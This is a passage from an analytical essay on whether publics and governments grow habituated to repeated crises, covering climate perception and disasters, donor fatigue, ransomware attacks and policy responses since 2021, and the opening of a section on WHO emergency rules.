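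The observer with a perfect memory in the previous section would also find a fifth hot summer less surprising than the first, but she would still know that it was hotter than the summers of the 1980s. In the baseline that Moore and colleagues estimated, years more than eight years back have no weight at all. It is a weighted average of past temperatures,

*B*(*y*) = *w*₂*T*(*y* − 2) + *w*₃*T*(*y* − 3) + … + *w*₈*T*(*y* − 8),

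where *T* is the temperature in a given year and the weights add up to 1. If the temperature rises steadily by *r* degrees a year, this year is warmer than the baseline by *r* × *L*, where *L* is the weighted average age of the years in it. With warming of 0.05°C a year and an *L* of 4, for example, every year feels 0.2°C warmer than normal. After eighty years the climate has warmed by 4°C, and the year still feels only 0.2°C too warm. The gap depends on how fast the climate is warming and not on how far it has already warmed.

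Moore and colleagues applied their estimated moving baseline to forty simulations of the century under very high emissions. American temperatures stayed only slightly above the baseline, and in 26 per cent of years they were below it, so those years would seem cooler than expected despite rapid warming.

The number of posts shows what people find worth mentioning, which matters for policy because public attention helps to open policy windows. It does not measure how much people want the government to act. Someone who has complained about the heat for five summers may have nothing new to post and still vote for a candidate who promises to cut emissions. The American polls on pollution showed a similar gap between attention and support for action. Conversely, a burst of posts about an unusual hot spell might be mostly jokes and photographs of thermometers.

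The data have other limits as a guide to public opinion. The posts cover less than three years, so the five-year effect comes from comparing places with different histories rather than following the same people. News organisations wrote less than 5 per cent of a sample of the posts, but editors may have influenced what other people posted about. In one rough check against beliefs, Moore and colleagues found that belief in climate change was linked to how warm a county's recent weather had been relative to the moving baseline, even after they allowed for its total warming since the 1980s. They call this result initial and say that the link between remarkability and support for climate policy is "not straightforward". They also studied only average temperatures, and suggest that people may be slower to treat storms, droughts, wildfires and floods as normal.

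### Showing gradual change as yes or no

If people miss a trend because their standard keeps shifting, a fixed standard might help them see it. Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025) describe in *Informing the Boiling Frog* how this idea came from Lake Carnegie in Princeton, New Jersey. The town had escaped dramatic floods and fires, but the lake had not frozen over for several years. Older residents remembered skating on it and felt the loss. A lake either freezes or does not, so anyone can compare this winter with one fifty years ago without remembering a temperature.

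*Perceived impact of climate change* (2025) reports experiments with 799 people. Some participants saw a chart of a fictional town's average winter temperature each year, and others saw a chart of whether its lake had frozen. The trends in the two charts were matched in strength. People who saw the lake chart thought that climate change had affected the town more. They also thought that its temperature had changed more, although only the other group had seen temperatures. Real data from lakes produced similar results. The difference in perceived impact was 0.40 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random viewer of the lake chart would give a higher rating than a random viewer of the temperature chart about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the charts made no difference.

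Some of this makes sense, because a small change in an average can greatly change how often conditions cross a threshold. Suppose a lake freezes when a winter's average temperature is below 0°C, and that these averages vary around their long-run average with a standard deviation of 2°C. If the long-run average rises from −1°C to 1°C, the lake will freeze in about three winters out of ten instead of about seven. Many people would notice that more easily than a two-degree rise.

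But the researchers think the charts also created an illusion. In a further experiment with about 400 people, those who saw yes-or-no data were more likely to report a sudden shift, and agreed more about when it happened, even though the underlying change was gradual. Charts like these may get people's attention partly by misleading them.

The experiments show that presentation can offset some of the effect of gradual change, at least for someone who sees the whole history at once. They do not show that presentation would still help after years of exposure. After fifteen winters without ice, children in Princeton might think of an unfrozen lake as normal, and people who had already seen many charts of it might find a new one no more interesting than another hot summer. Liu and colleagues also leave open whether people who perceive more change do anything about it.

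### Repeated exposure and concern about climate change

The most direct evidence that concern weakens comes from Britain. *Come Rain or Shine* (Sansone, 2026) combined local temperature records with a survey that returns to the same households over many years. Interviews fell before or after hot spells more or less by chance, so comparing the answers shows how heat affected people's views. Extreme heat raised concern about climate change by about 3 per cent of its average level, and the effect faded within two or three months. Exposure built up over several years, however, lowered concern. Habituation alone would not explain this reversal, since it would only bring the effect of each new hot spell closer to zero. A shifting baseline might, because people who have come to expect heat could see an ordinary summer as a sign that nothing is wrong.

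Another study of Britain suggests that the effects of exposure accumulate. Lohmann and Kontoleon (2023) compared people in England and Wales who had been through floods or heatwaves with similar people who had not. Both kinds of event made people more likely to believe that climate change would affect the country within thirty years, but on average had little effect on their concern about it or on their habits. However, Cambridge Judge Business School's *How much climate change exposure do we need to change attitudes* reports that many heatwave summers in a row raised concern significantly.

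The results may differ because Sansone added up departures from normal temperature, while Lohmann and Kontoleon counted heatwaves, which tend to come with health warnings and news reports. A series of distinct, unpleasant events may have a cumulative effect on people that a series of warm months does not. This would fit the laboratory finding that animals get used to weak stimuli faster than to strong ones, but nobody seems to have tested this explanation by using both measures in one study.

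Disasters and unusual weather also had different effects in Australia. *Study shows disaster can sway votes but won't deliver climate action* (Darnell, 2026) describes research led by Omid Ghasemi of the University of New South Wales, which tracked beliefs, votes and solar panel installation across postcodes from 2013 to 2022. Disasters such as bushfires and floods briefly shifted beliefs and votes, while longer periods of unusual weather changed neither attitudes nor behaviour. A brief effect does not by itself show habituation, because each new flood might move voters as much as the last, as happened with flood insurance.

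Several recent studies find more worry among people who have experienced more disasters. The University of Amsterdam's *Extreme weather shapes climate change perceptions worldwide* (2025) reports that, in a poll covering more than 140 countries, people who had lived through extreme weather were more likely to take the risks of climate change seriously. *Climate change anxiety among psychiatric outpatients* (2026) found that patients who had experienced more disasters were more anxious about climate change. *Mental health after compounding natural hazard exposure in New South Wales* (2026) studied young Australians who had all been exposed to natural hazards between 2019 and 2023. Those exposed to compounding disasters had more symptoms of anxiety and of alcohol and drug misuse. Statistically, anxiety about climate change accounted for all of the link between compounding disasters and symptoms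 of depression, anxiety and stress.

These results agree with Garfin and colleagues' findings after Florida's hurricanes. They deserve as much weight as the evidence for fading, but they describe a different group of people. Most people in a warming country experience climate change as slightly hotter weather, while a minority lose a home or fear for their lives. All these studies are consistent with the majority getting used to the weather while the minority grows more distressed with each disaster. An average across the whole population could then show neither change.

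The studies of distress can't establish cause and effect. The Australian study relied on a single survey, and anxious people may remember more disasters or be more likely to call a bad storm a disaster. Anxiety doesn't necessarily lead to political demands either, for reasons that also applied in Florida.

Pressure accumulates only if people also see each event as another instance of the same problem. *Extreme weather event attribution predicts climate policy support across the world* (Cologna, Meiler and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 71,922 people in 68 countries about five climate policies. It compares their answers with the share of each country's population exposed to seven kinds of extreme weather over recent decades. For five of the seven, including heatwaves, river floods and tropical cyclones, exposure did not predict support. Support was higher in countries more exposed to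 wildfires and lower in countries more exposed to heavy rain, but neither result held up in further checks.

Support for climate policy was higher among people who believed that climate change had made extreme weather in their country worse. The belief may cause the support, or people who already favour climate policy may be quicker to blame climate change for a storm. Either way, repeated floods would not build pressure to cut emissions if people saw each one as bad luck. Inside Climate News' *Many People Aren’t Connecting the Dots Between Climate Change and Extreme Weather* describes research in which Americans who had more hot, dry days were more likely to say they had personally experienced global warming, while those who had heavier rainfall were not. Cologna and colleagues did not measure how often each person had been exposed to extreme weather, so their study cannot show whether later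 events matter less than the first.

### Do donors get tired of disasters?

Fundraisers often worry about "donor fatigue", which is disaster fatigue as it affects giving. The social psychologist Hanna Zagefka has found that even people without this fatigue might give less to repeat victims, because they believe the victims have got used to suffering.

Zagefka (2022) uses the term "habituation fallacy" for the belief that people who have survived earlier disasters suffer less from a new one, and examined it in six studies with 1,010 participants. In one study, participants judged how much the victims of various disasters were suffering, and Zagefka varied what they read about the victims' past. A sizeable majority thought that first-time victims would suffer more than people who had survived other disasters. Participants who held this belief saw less trauma in repeat victims and were less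 inclined to help them. The last two studies tested whether the belief affects willingness to help, and found that it reduced willingness to help repeat victims but not first-time victims.

In an essay for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Zagefka explains why the belief is usually wrong. Moderate hardship may leave people more resilient than no hardship, but repeated severe trauma makes further trauma harder to bear. Zagefka also suggests that the belief helps explain why people gave more generously to Ukraine than to Afghanistan, which has a much longer history of war. It may, but the countries also differ in many other ways that matter to donors, including their distance from Europe and their news coverage. The studies measured what people said they would do, so they don't show how much money the belief costs repeat victims.

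Donation data give only weak support to the idea of fatigue. Three very destructive hurricanes, Harvey, Irma and Maria, struck the United States and its territories within about a month in 2017. The Conversation's *Why Puerto Rico is getting the brunt of donor fatigue* reports that a month after Maria, the last of the three, the Red Cross had raised just $31.6 million for its victims, although the storm may have done about $95 billion of damage, nearly as much as Irma. But Maria's main victims were in Puerto Rico, and many Americans on the mainland did not know that Puerto Ricans were fellow citizens, so Maria might have drawn less money even if it had come first.

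The fundraising platform GlobalGiving looked at donations to thousands of charities after six major disasters in two months of the same year. In a post on Beth Kanter's blog, its staff reported no major evidence of donor fatigue. GlobalGiving has an interest in reporting this, and its users may be unusually committed donors, but the analysis at least compares several disasters that happened close together.

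Deryugina and Marx (2020) tested the related idea that people have a fixed sum to give, so that each disaster takes money from other causes. In *Is the Supply of Charitable Donations Fixed*, they used American tax data to study giving after deadly tornadoes. Households in the same state as a tornado but more than twenty miles from its path gave about $2 million more in total for each person killed, and charities in their areas did not lose money as a result. People seem to have found extra money to give. The study does not show whether they would respond as generously to a fifth tornado, but it weakens the argument that giving must fall because earlier appeals have used up the money.

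### From concern to policy

Even where concern rises, people may not want their government to spend more on prevention. In *Ready When the Big One Comes*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between preparing for disasters and providing relief afterwards. The median person gave about 48 per cent to preparation. People whose households had suffered heavily from disasters in the past ten years chose almost the same split as those who had suffered little. There was also no clear difference between people from counties with high and low official figures for disaster injuries and damage. Patient people, by contrast, gave about $2 million more to preparation than impatient ones.

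Bechtel and Mannino suspected that disasters teach people about the danger but not about how to reduce it. They told some participants that better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. This information raised preferred spending on preparation by about $5 million, from $44 million. Years of living with disasters had no comparable effect. The study does not test habituation, because its measure of exposure cannot distinguish one terrible flood from several bad ones. But the results suggest that when demand for prevention is weak after the tenth disaster, it may have been just as weak after the first.

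Local governments sometimes act. Rosbach, in *Natural disasters must be unusual or deadly to prompt local climate policy*, describes a study by Leanne Giordono, Hilary Boudet and Alexander Gard-Murray of fifteen extreme weather events in the United States between 2012 and 2017. They looked for combinations of conditions that preceded new policies to prepare for future disasters. Every combination included an event that had killed many people or led to a presidential disaster declaration. The other condition was focused media coverage in communities that leaned Democratic and earlier experience of uncommon weather in those that leaned Republican.

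The Republican-leaning communities are slight evidence for accumulation, since a disaster seems to have had more effect where others had come before it. The resulting policies were modest. Communities built levees, fire breaks and tornado shelters, and the researchers found none that tried to cut emissions in response. Habituation isn't needed to explain this preference, because a shelter protects the town that pays for it, while most of the benefit of cutting a town's emissions goes to people elsewhere. Fifteen cases are too few to show how common either path is, and the study included no communities that had escaped extreme weather.

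National governments seem to respond even less. In *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021) tested whether 85 countries improved their disaster policies more after disasters had been more frequent or severe than usual for that country. They measured policy change using the scores, from 1 to 5, that countries gave their own progress in reducing disaster risk under a United Nations agreement. They compared the change in scores between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015 with disasters in the earlier period.

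They did not, and if anything they improved slightly less. The scores may exaggerate this, because officials might rate their own country lower after a disaster exposes its weaknesses. Countries also varied widely around the average. Chile and Japan both suffered far more deaths than usual, yet Chile's score rose by 0.85 points while Japan's hardly moved. The number of disasters alone does not explain such differences.

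Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet (2026), in *Focusing attention, defocusing policy*, offer an explanation in which people become more worried and policy still gets weaker. In their model, voters form a belief about how dangerous the climate will be next year:

perceived hazard = *ρH* − *αm* + *ψD* + *θψ*(*D* − *p*).

Here *H* is the present hazard, of which a share *ρ* persists, and *m* is spending on mitigation (measures that reduce climate change). *D* is 1 if a disaster has struck and 0 if not, *p* is the probability people assigned to it beforehand, and *ψ* is how informative a disaster really is about future danger. The last term is an overreaction to surprise, and *θ* sets its size. The perceived hazard is therefore (1 + *θ*)*ψ* higher after a year with a disaster than after a year without one.

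The disaster also destroys a share of the country's output, and the government must pay for rebuilding out of what is left, which leaves less for mitigation. Mitigation rises if the extra fear outweighs this loss of resources and falls if it does not. Doubling the damage roughly doubles both effects, so a worse disaster does not necessarily bring more mitigation. For very severe disasters, the loss of resources may outweigh the fear, because each further loss of income hurts more than the last. For example, if the value of an extra unit of consumption is 1 divided by total consumption, a fall from 60 to 57 raises that value by 5.3 per cent, and a fall twice as large, from 60 to 54, raises it by 11.1 per cent.

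Galanis and colleagues model a single disaster, but their equation has an implication for repeated ones. When a disaster strikes, people overestimate the danger by *θψ*(1 − *p*), where *p* is how likely they thought the disaster was. The overestimate is 0.95*θψ* if they thought it had a 5 per cent chance of happening, but 0.5*θψ* if they thought it had a 50 per cent chance. People therefore overreact less to disasters they expected, which resembles habituation. However, people who expect disasters also underestimate the danger more after a quiet year, so the difference between their estimates after a disaster and after a quiet year stays the same.

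Repeated disasters could do more damage to climate policy through their effect on the budget. In Galanis and colleagues' worked example, mitigation reaches its lowest point about eight years after the disaster and remains below normal for well over a decade. A country that suffered a severe disaster every five years would not recover from one before the next. Its climate policy could weaken with each disaster while its citizens grew steadily more alarmed.

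Galanis and colleagues use the example of 1990, when eight major storms hit Western Europe. Finland, the Netherlands, Luxembourg and Denmark had far more weather disasters than usual that year. These four and twelve other countries in the region had passed no mitigation laws in the 1980s, and over the next decade the four passed fewer than the rest. Polls suggest that concern about global warming rose more between 1989 and 1991 in countries where the storms did more damage.

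Galanis and colleagues say that data from sixteen countries cannot test their theory. Counting laws is also a crude way to measure policy, because a carbon tax, such as the one Denmark had by 1992, counts the same as a minor programme. Their model is most useful as a guide to what to look for. If concern about storms has risen while policy has weakened, the public has not become habituated, and a lack of money may be the reason. Galanis and colleagues suggest remedies such as disaster insurance, relief funds arranged in advance and climate budgets that governments cannot spend on rebuilding. If these measures led to more mitigation after the next storm, that would be evidence that a lack of money, not concern, had been holding it back.

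## Ransomware attacks since 2021

Insurance and relief funds can leave a government more money for prevention, but they can also make prevention seem less urgent. Ransomware is the clearest example, because an industry grew up within a few years to deal with it. Criminals use this malicious software to lock a victim's computers or steal its data, then demand money to unlock the computers or keep the data private. Many gangs rent their software to partners, who carry out the attacks and share the proceeds.

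Gangs had carried out ransomware attacks for years, and in 2017 the WannaCry attack hit hospitals and companies in about 150 countries. The attacks of 2021 were the first to put ransomware on the agenda of a summit between the American and Russian presidents.

### From Colonial Pipeline to Jaguar Land Rover

On 7 May 2021 a gang called DarkSide locked computers at Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the American east coast. The company shut the pipeline for five days. Drivers queued for petrol, thousands of filling stations ran dry, and the story led American news for most of a week. Colonial paid about $4.4 million in bitcoin, and the Justice Department later recovered roughly half. Over the next two months, attackers crippled Ireland's health service and shut plants belonging to the meat company JBS, which paid $11 million. They also used software from the firm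 Kaseya to reach as many as 1,500 businesses.

Governments responded quickly. Within three weeks of the Colonial attack, the US Transportation Security Administration ordered pipeline operators to report cyber incidents within 12 hours. In June President Biden met President Putin in Geneva and gave him a list of 16 kinds of critical infrastructure that should be off limits to attack, and they agreed that their experts would hold talks. In October the White House convened some thirty countries in what became the Counter Ransomware Initiative. In January 2022 Russia arrested 14 suspected members of REvil, the gang behind the JBS and Kaseya attacks. In March Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24.

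The next large attack began in April 2022, when the Conti gang hit Costa Rica's finance ministry and then more than two dozen other public bodies. Tax and customs systems stopped working, and business groups estimated losses of tens of millions of dollars a day. At the end of May another gang forced the country's public hospitals back to paper records. Costa Rica refused to pay and declared a national emergency. The United States offered up to $10 million for information about Conti's leaders, and in March 2023 it promised $25 million to strengthen Costa Rica's cyber defences. The attacks drew much less attention abroad than the Colonial Pipeline attack had.

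In February 2024 the ALPHV gang attacked Change Healthcare, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth that handles about 15 billion medical transactions a year. Pharmacies could not check patients' insurance, and many doctors and hospitals went unpaid for weeks. UnitedHealth paid a $22 million ransom, put its costs for the year at about $3.1 billion, and later estimated that the attackers had taken data on about 190 million people. The attack made national news, though its effects were harder to film than queues for petrol. Committees in both houses of Congress questioned UnitedHealth's chief executive, and in December the health department proposed stricter security rules. Congress passed no law on hospitals' cyber security within the year.

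British companies suffered the best-known attacks of 2025. Marks & Spencer stopped taking online orders for about six weeks from April and expected to lose about £300 million in profit, while the Co-op struggled to fill its shelves. Jaguar Land Rover halted production for about five weeks from the start of September. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* counts the Jaguar Land Rover attack as ransomware and puts the economic damage at more than $2.5 billion, although the company did not say at the time what kind of attack it was. The attacks stayed in the British news for weeks. Police arrested four people over the retail attacks in July, and the government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to Jaguar Land Rover so it could pay its suppliers. In November the government introduced a cyber security bill that it had promised the year before.

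The April breach of Canvas, an education platform that more than 8,000 institutions use, may have been the largest attack of 2026. *Timeline of major 2026 cyberattacks as threats surge* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that the attackers claimed to have data on 275 million people, while public filings confirm about 18,400. Because the claim is about 15,000 times the confirmed figure, neither voters nor officials could know how large a response the breach deserved.

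The attacks on Change Healthcare and Jaguar Land Rover cost far more than the one on Colonial Pipeline, yet neither led to a summit. This is consistent with governments growing used to ransomware, but it would look much the same if they had simply responded most strongly to the attack that voters noticed most. Colonial's shutdown affected millions of drivers at once. Governments also differed in what they could do. The US agency that oversees pipelines could issue orders immediately, while the health department had to propose a rule and invite comments. Costa Rica lacked the power to bring Putin to a meeting.

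### How ransomware became a business cost

A company with cyber insurance can usually respond to a ransomware attack without asking government ministers for help. The insurer sends a lawyer, investigators and often a professional negotiator. The investigators find out how the attackers got in and whether the company can restore its files from backups. If it can't, or if the stolen data is sensitive, the negotiator bargains over the ransom. A specialist checks that the gang isn't under sanctions and pays the ransom in cryptocurrency, and the insurer may reimburse the company.

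Cyber insurance was already spreading before the Colonial Pipeline attack. The US Government Accountability Office reported that 47 per cent of one large broker's clients had cyber cover in 2020, up from 26 per cent in 2016. The attacks then pushed up prices. The broker Marsh found that American cyber insurance cost 130 per cent more in the last quarter of 2021 than a year earlier. Insurers also began to require precautions such as offline backups and a second check on logins. Prices fell from 2023, although the attacks continued.

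Unlike American flood insurance prices, cyber insurance prices responded to the attacks, so companies had a reason to protect themselves without a new law. Prices later fell, perhaps because the precautions worked, because insurers were competing harder for customers, or both. Either way, a finance director whose premium fell had little reason to lobby for government action.

The British attacks suggest what happens when insurance covers only part of the loss. Marks & Spencer received £100 million from its insurers. Jaguar Land Rover reportedly had no cyber insurance, and its shutdown threatened thousands of suppliers. The government offered financial help to Jaguar Land Rover but not to Marks & Spencer. This is what we would expect if insurance keeps losses from becoming a problem for ministers, but two cases are weak evidence, and a car maker with a long supply chain would probably have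 had a stronger claim to help even if it had been insured.

Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has required cyber policies sold in its market to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. Companies can therefore insure against frequent, moderate attacks, but governments remain responsible for rare, catastrophic ones. Years of handling moderate attacks well may make the risk of a catastrophic one seem less pressing than it is.

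Reporting rules have also made attacks more routine. Since December 2023, companies listed on American stock exchanges have had four working days to disclose a cyber incident once they decide it is material, meaning important to investors. The 2022 law on critical infrastructure will require many more reports, although the agency in charge missed its October 2025 deadline for the detailed rules. These requirements give officials better information, but they don't prohibit ransom payments or set a minimum standard of security, so a company can comply fully and remain vulnerable to attack.

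The British government announced on 3 December that it would ban public bodies, including schools, councils and hospitals, and critical infrastructure providers from paying ransoms, which is one of the usual ways of handling an attack (Jones, 2026, *UK to enact ransomware payments ban for public sector and critical infrastructure*). Large and medium-sized businesses will have to report attacks. The government first proposed a ban in January 2025, before the attack on Marks & Spencer, so the remedy existed before the disasters that may have helped it become policy, as Kingdon would expect.

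### Counting attacks and payments

Anyone testing for habituation needs to know whether attacks were becoming more or less harmful. The two best-known series on payments come from the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which collects reports of suspicious transactions from banks and other financial firms, and from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency. FinCEN's *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025) counts incidents by the date they happened. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* gives Chainalysis's estimates of the share of victims who paid.

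| Year | Incidents, FinCEN | Payments, FinCEN | Payments worldwide, Chainalysis | Share of victims paying, Chainalysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1,403 | – | – | – |
| 2022 | 1,206 | about $620 million | – | 78.9% |
| 2023 | 1,512 | $1.1 billion | – | 72.2% |
| 2024 | 1,476 | $734 million | $892 million | 63.8% |
| 2025 | – | – | $820 million so far traced | 28.8% |

Ransomware payments peaked in 2023 and have been lower since. Chainalysis expects its 2025 figure to rise to about $900 million as it traces more transactions, roughly level with 2024. The Record reports that Chainalysis attributes the falling share of victims who pay to better preparation by companies and greater scrutiny from regulators. Police operations also broke up several large gangs, and some of the smaller ones that replaced them use software so poor that victims can unlock their files without paying.

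FinCEN's figures cover only what financial firms report, and they include attempted payments as well as completed ones. The table's 2022 payment figure is calculated from FinCEN's statement that payments rose 77 per cent in 2023. With that figure, the three years add up to about $2.45 billion, while FinCEN gives the total only as "more than $2.1 billion". The total for 2023, the supposed record year, isn't comparable with the 2021 total in an earlier FinCEN report, which grouped payments by filing date. Orrick's *FinCEN reports significant increase in ransomware-related BSA filings in 2021* (2022) summarises that report, which found nearly $1.2 billion in 2021, more than in 2023.

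The two series also differ on the median payment, which for 2024 was $155,257 in FinCEN's data and $12,738 in Chainalysis's. Perhaps banks notice large payments by companies and miss many small ones. Chainalysis's median rose to $59,565 in 2025, which is how revenue could hold steady while a much smaller share of victims paid.

Counts of attacks rely heavily on the websites where gangs name their victims, usually to punish those who refuse to pay. Stevenson cites 7,561 organisations named in the first nine months of 2026, about 40 per cent more than in the same period of 2025. *Ransomware Attacks Reach Record High for 2026* (Palmer, 2026) counts 1,073 victims in August alone. These lists grow when more victims refuse to pay, even if the number of attacks does not. On Chainalysis's figures, the share refusing rose from 36.2 per cent in 2024 to 71.2 per cent in 2025. If gangs had attacked equally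 many organisations in both years and named only those that refused, the lists would have almost doubled. The number of claimed attacks actually rose by 50 per cent. Gangs also invent victims and name some who later pay, so this is only a rough check, but the record number of claimed attacks in 2025 may partly reflect more victims refusing to pay.

Other evidence from 2026 is mixed. The security company Forescout counted 25 per cent more ransomware attacks in the first half of the year than in the same period of 2025. The Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, an American nonprofit, counted about 10 per cent fewer data breaches of all kinds, although only 21 states publish the reports they receive. A government that responded less in 2026 than in 2021 might have grown used to ransomware, but it could also cite figures suggesting that victims were coping better.

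### Investors and customers

Share prices offer a cleaner test of whether breaches lose their power to shock, because investors risk money on their judgment. In an event study, researchers first estimate how a company's shares usually move with the market. They then compare the actual return around the announcement of a breach with the return they would have expected:

abnormal return = *R* − (*a* + *bR*ₘ),

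where *R* is the return on the share, *R*ₘ is the return on the market, and *a* and *b* come from the company's earlier prices. For example, if *a* is 0 and *b* is 1.2, a 1 per cent fall in the market should come with a 1.2 per cent fall in the share. If the share falls 3 per cent, the abnormal return is −1.8 per cent.

Gordon, Loeb and Zhou (2011) used a more elaborate version of this method to compare breaches before and after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Breaches lowered share prices overall, with the largest falls after those that made systems unavailable. But the overall effect was significantly smaller after the attacks. They suggest that as the news media reported more breaches that did not devastate companies, investors came to expect breaches to cost less. Companies may also have become better at recovering, and customers less inclined to leave.

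This is some of the best evidence of a weaker response to repeated cyber incidents, but investors seem to have been learning more than growing bored. They had watched many companies survive attacks and had good reason to expect that the next one would too. The market could also react weakly to an attack that does great harm to the public, because a share price reflects only what the company loses. For example, a hospital chain's shares might hardly move after an attack that delayed thousands of operations.

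The study also predates most large ransomware attacks, which tend to make systems unavailable, the type of attack that hurt share prices most. A serious enough breach can still alarm investors. *A Review of Empirical Literature in Information Security* (Sokol and Wang, 2023) reports that in 2017 the credit-reporting company Equifax lost $4 billion in market value in the first week after it announced a breach affecting about 147 million people. This is a single case, chosen because it was dramatic, so it doesn't show whether the average reaction had recovered.

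Surveys suggest that many customers take breaches calmly. In a 2016 RAND Corporation study, about a quarter of American adults recalled being notified of a breach of their data in the past year, and only 11 per cent of those affected stopped dealing with the company. The same year, researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology reported on interviews with 40 people about using computers. More than half had expressed weariness with security, although nobody had asked about it. This "security fatigue", as the researchers called it, came from constant passwords and warnings as well as from breaches, so it is closer to disaster fatigue than to habituation.

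Neither study tested whether a fifth breach matters less to someone than the first. Juhee Kwon and Eric Johnson came closer in a 2015 study of American hospitals, which found that the breaches a hospital accumulated over three years reduced its number of patients if it had local competitors. Patients who tolerated one breach may have left after several, which would mean that the effect of breaches accumulates. People may also stay with a company after a breach because leaving is inconvenient, or because its competitors have had breaches too.

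### What governments have promised each other

The Counter Ransomware Initiative is not based on a treaty. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, recalled in *Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the 5th International Counter Ransomware Initiative* (2025) that it began with just over 30 members and that American leadership was pivotal in bringing them together. Nearly all the member governments signed a pledge against paying ransoms at the 2023 summit, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Outcomes from the 2023 Counter Ransomware Initiative* (2023). The pledge covers governments' own institutions and leaves companies free to pay.

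Much of the Counter Ransomware Initiative's later work helps countries and companies cope with attacks. Computer Weekly reports that at the 2024 summit the United States launched a fund to give members rapid help after an attack, and that insurance bodies endorsed guidance for victims. In *Our Shared Vision and Commitment* (2025), the initiative's 74 members promised to build "collective resilience", share information and deny criminals a safe haven. These political commitments are not legally binding.

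The Counter Ransomware Initiative had grown to 76 countries and organisations by its October 2026 summit in Singapore, but that summit was the first to end without a published joint statement (Pérez-Alonso, 2026, *Is the Counter Ransomware Initiative Keeping Up With Ransomware?*).

The *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (Council of the European Union, 2025) would legally require each party to make it a crime to break into computer systems, damage data or seriously disrupt a system, all of which ransomware gangs do. Parties would have to give one another "the widest measure" of legal help in investigating such crimes and collecting electronic evidence. A country that refuses to extradite a suspect only because the suspect is its own citizen would have to submit the case to its prosecutors if asked.

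That last duty matters because Russia's constitution forbids the extradition of Russian citizens. But prosecutors only have to treat the case as they would a comparable domestic one, so they could decline to bring charges. A country may also refuse extradition if it has substantial grounds to believe that the request is meant to punish someone for their political opinions. The convention therefore gives governments a legal basis to cooperate, but those that don't want to have several ways to avoid it.

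The UN Cybercrime Convention has not come into force. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, reports that 96 countries had signed it by 4 December, but only three of the necessary 40 had ratified it. The United States had not signed. Russia, which first proposed the treaty, planned to submit it to parliament with reservations by the end of the year, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*.

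The parties also disagree about what the treaty is for. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes Russian and Chinese proposals for a protocol that would add many more crimes. Russia's list includes extremism and offences involving historical content. The European Union, Britain, Norway and New Zealand want evidence of a gap in existing law before they add anything. In January 2026 governments failed to agree on rules for the conference that will oversee the convention, mainly because they disagreed about how far outside groups could take part.

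The convention is poor evidence that the attacks of 2021 led to a treaty, because the General Assembly set up the negotiations in December 2019, at Russia's urging. Ransomware may have made some governments more willing to finish the text. The slow ratification doesn't show that governments lost interest in ransomware, since many had never seen this treaty as the answer to it.

### The invasion of Ukraine as a rival explanation

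Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 may explain the loss of momentum better than habituation does. Orrick reports that FinCEN found links to Russia in roughly three quarters of the ransomware incidents reported in the second half of 2021. If most of the gangs were in Russia, the most valuable cooperation was for Russia to arrest them. In April 2022 a Russian security official said that the United States had closed the two countries' channel on cybersecurity.

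If the war was the cause, cooperation that needed Russia should have stopped suddenly in early 2022, while other countries carried on much as before. Habituation would have weakened governments' response more gradually, including in areas where Russia had no say.

The US-Russian talks fit the first pattern. They produced arrests in January 2022 and ended within months, before most of the attacks that supposedly made people lose interest. The talks may have been of little use even before the war in Ukraine. In September 2021 the deputy director of the FBI said there was no sign that Russia was cracking down on the gangs, and it is unclear whether the January arrests would have led to many more.

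Cooperation among other countries also fits this explanation fairly well, since habituated governments would probably have done less. The Counter Ransomware Initiative more than doubled its membership after 2021 and agreed on its ransom pledge nearly two years into the war. British and American police together disrupted the LockBit gang in February 2024. Virtual Routes' *The long road to holding ransomware criminals accountable* (2026) added 20 government measures and other developments from July to September 2026 to its tracker.

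The war explains much less about the response to Change Healthcare, because Congress could set security standards for American hospitals without Russia's cooperation. Habituation could account for its inaction, but so could the cost to hospitals of meeting such standards and the money that kept them running after the attack. UnitedHealth lent providers about $9 billion and Medicare advanced more than $3 billion. Once doctors and hospitals could pay their staff, legislators no longer had their most urgent reason to act. This absorption would have weakened the pressure for a law even if Change Healthcare had been the first large ransomware attack.

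The war also can't easily explain why the 2026 summit ended without a joint statement, since Russia had never belonged to the initiative and the summits from 2022 to 2025 had all produced one. Governments may have lost interest, or the initiative may have depended on American leadership that had weakened, but we can't tell which from a single missing statement.

Britain's ban on ransom payments is the hardest part of the record to reconcile with habituation. The government adopted a stricter policy after years of attacks, when cooperation with Russia was no more likely than before. It did not need other countries to agree, and the ban applies mostly to bodies it already funds or regulates.

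## Disease outbreaks from SARS to mpox

Countries have to work together to stop a contagious disease, unlike a ban on ransom payments, which Britain can impose alone. Governments have cooperated on outbreaks since the nineteenth century, and since 2003 two outbreaks, SARS and COVID-19, have led to new binding rules. But funding and public interest have repeatedly fallen after outbreaks. Disease is therefore a case where attention keeps rising and falling but sometimes produces laws that remain.

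### How the World Health Organization declares an emergency

The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, acts under the International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country. A government must report an event to WHO within 24 hours if it meets at least two of four criteria: it seriously affects public health, it is unusual or unexpected, it is likely to spread abroad, and it is likely to lead to restrictions on travel or trade. WHO can also act on unofficial reports.

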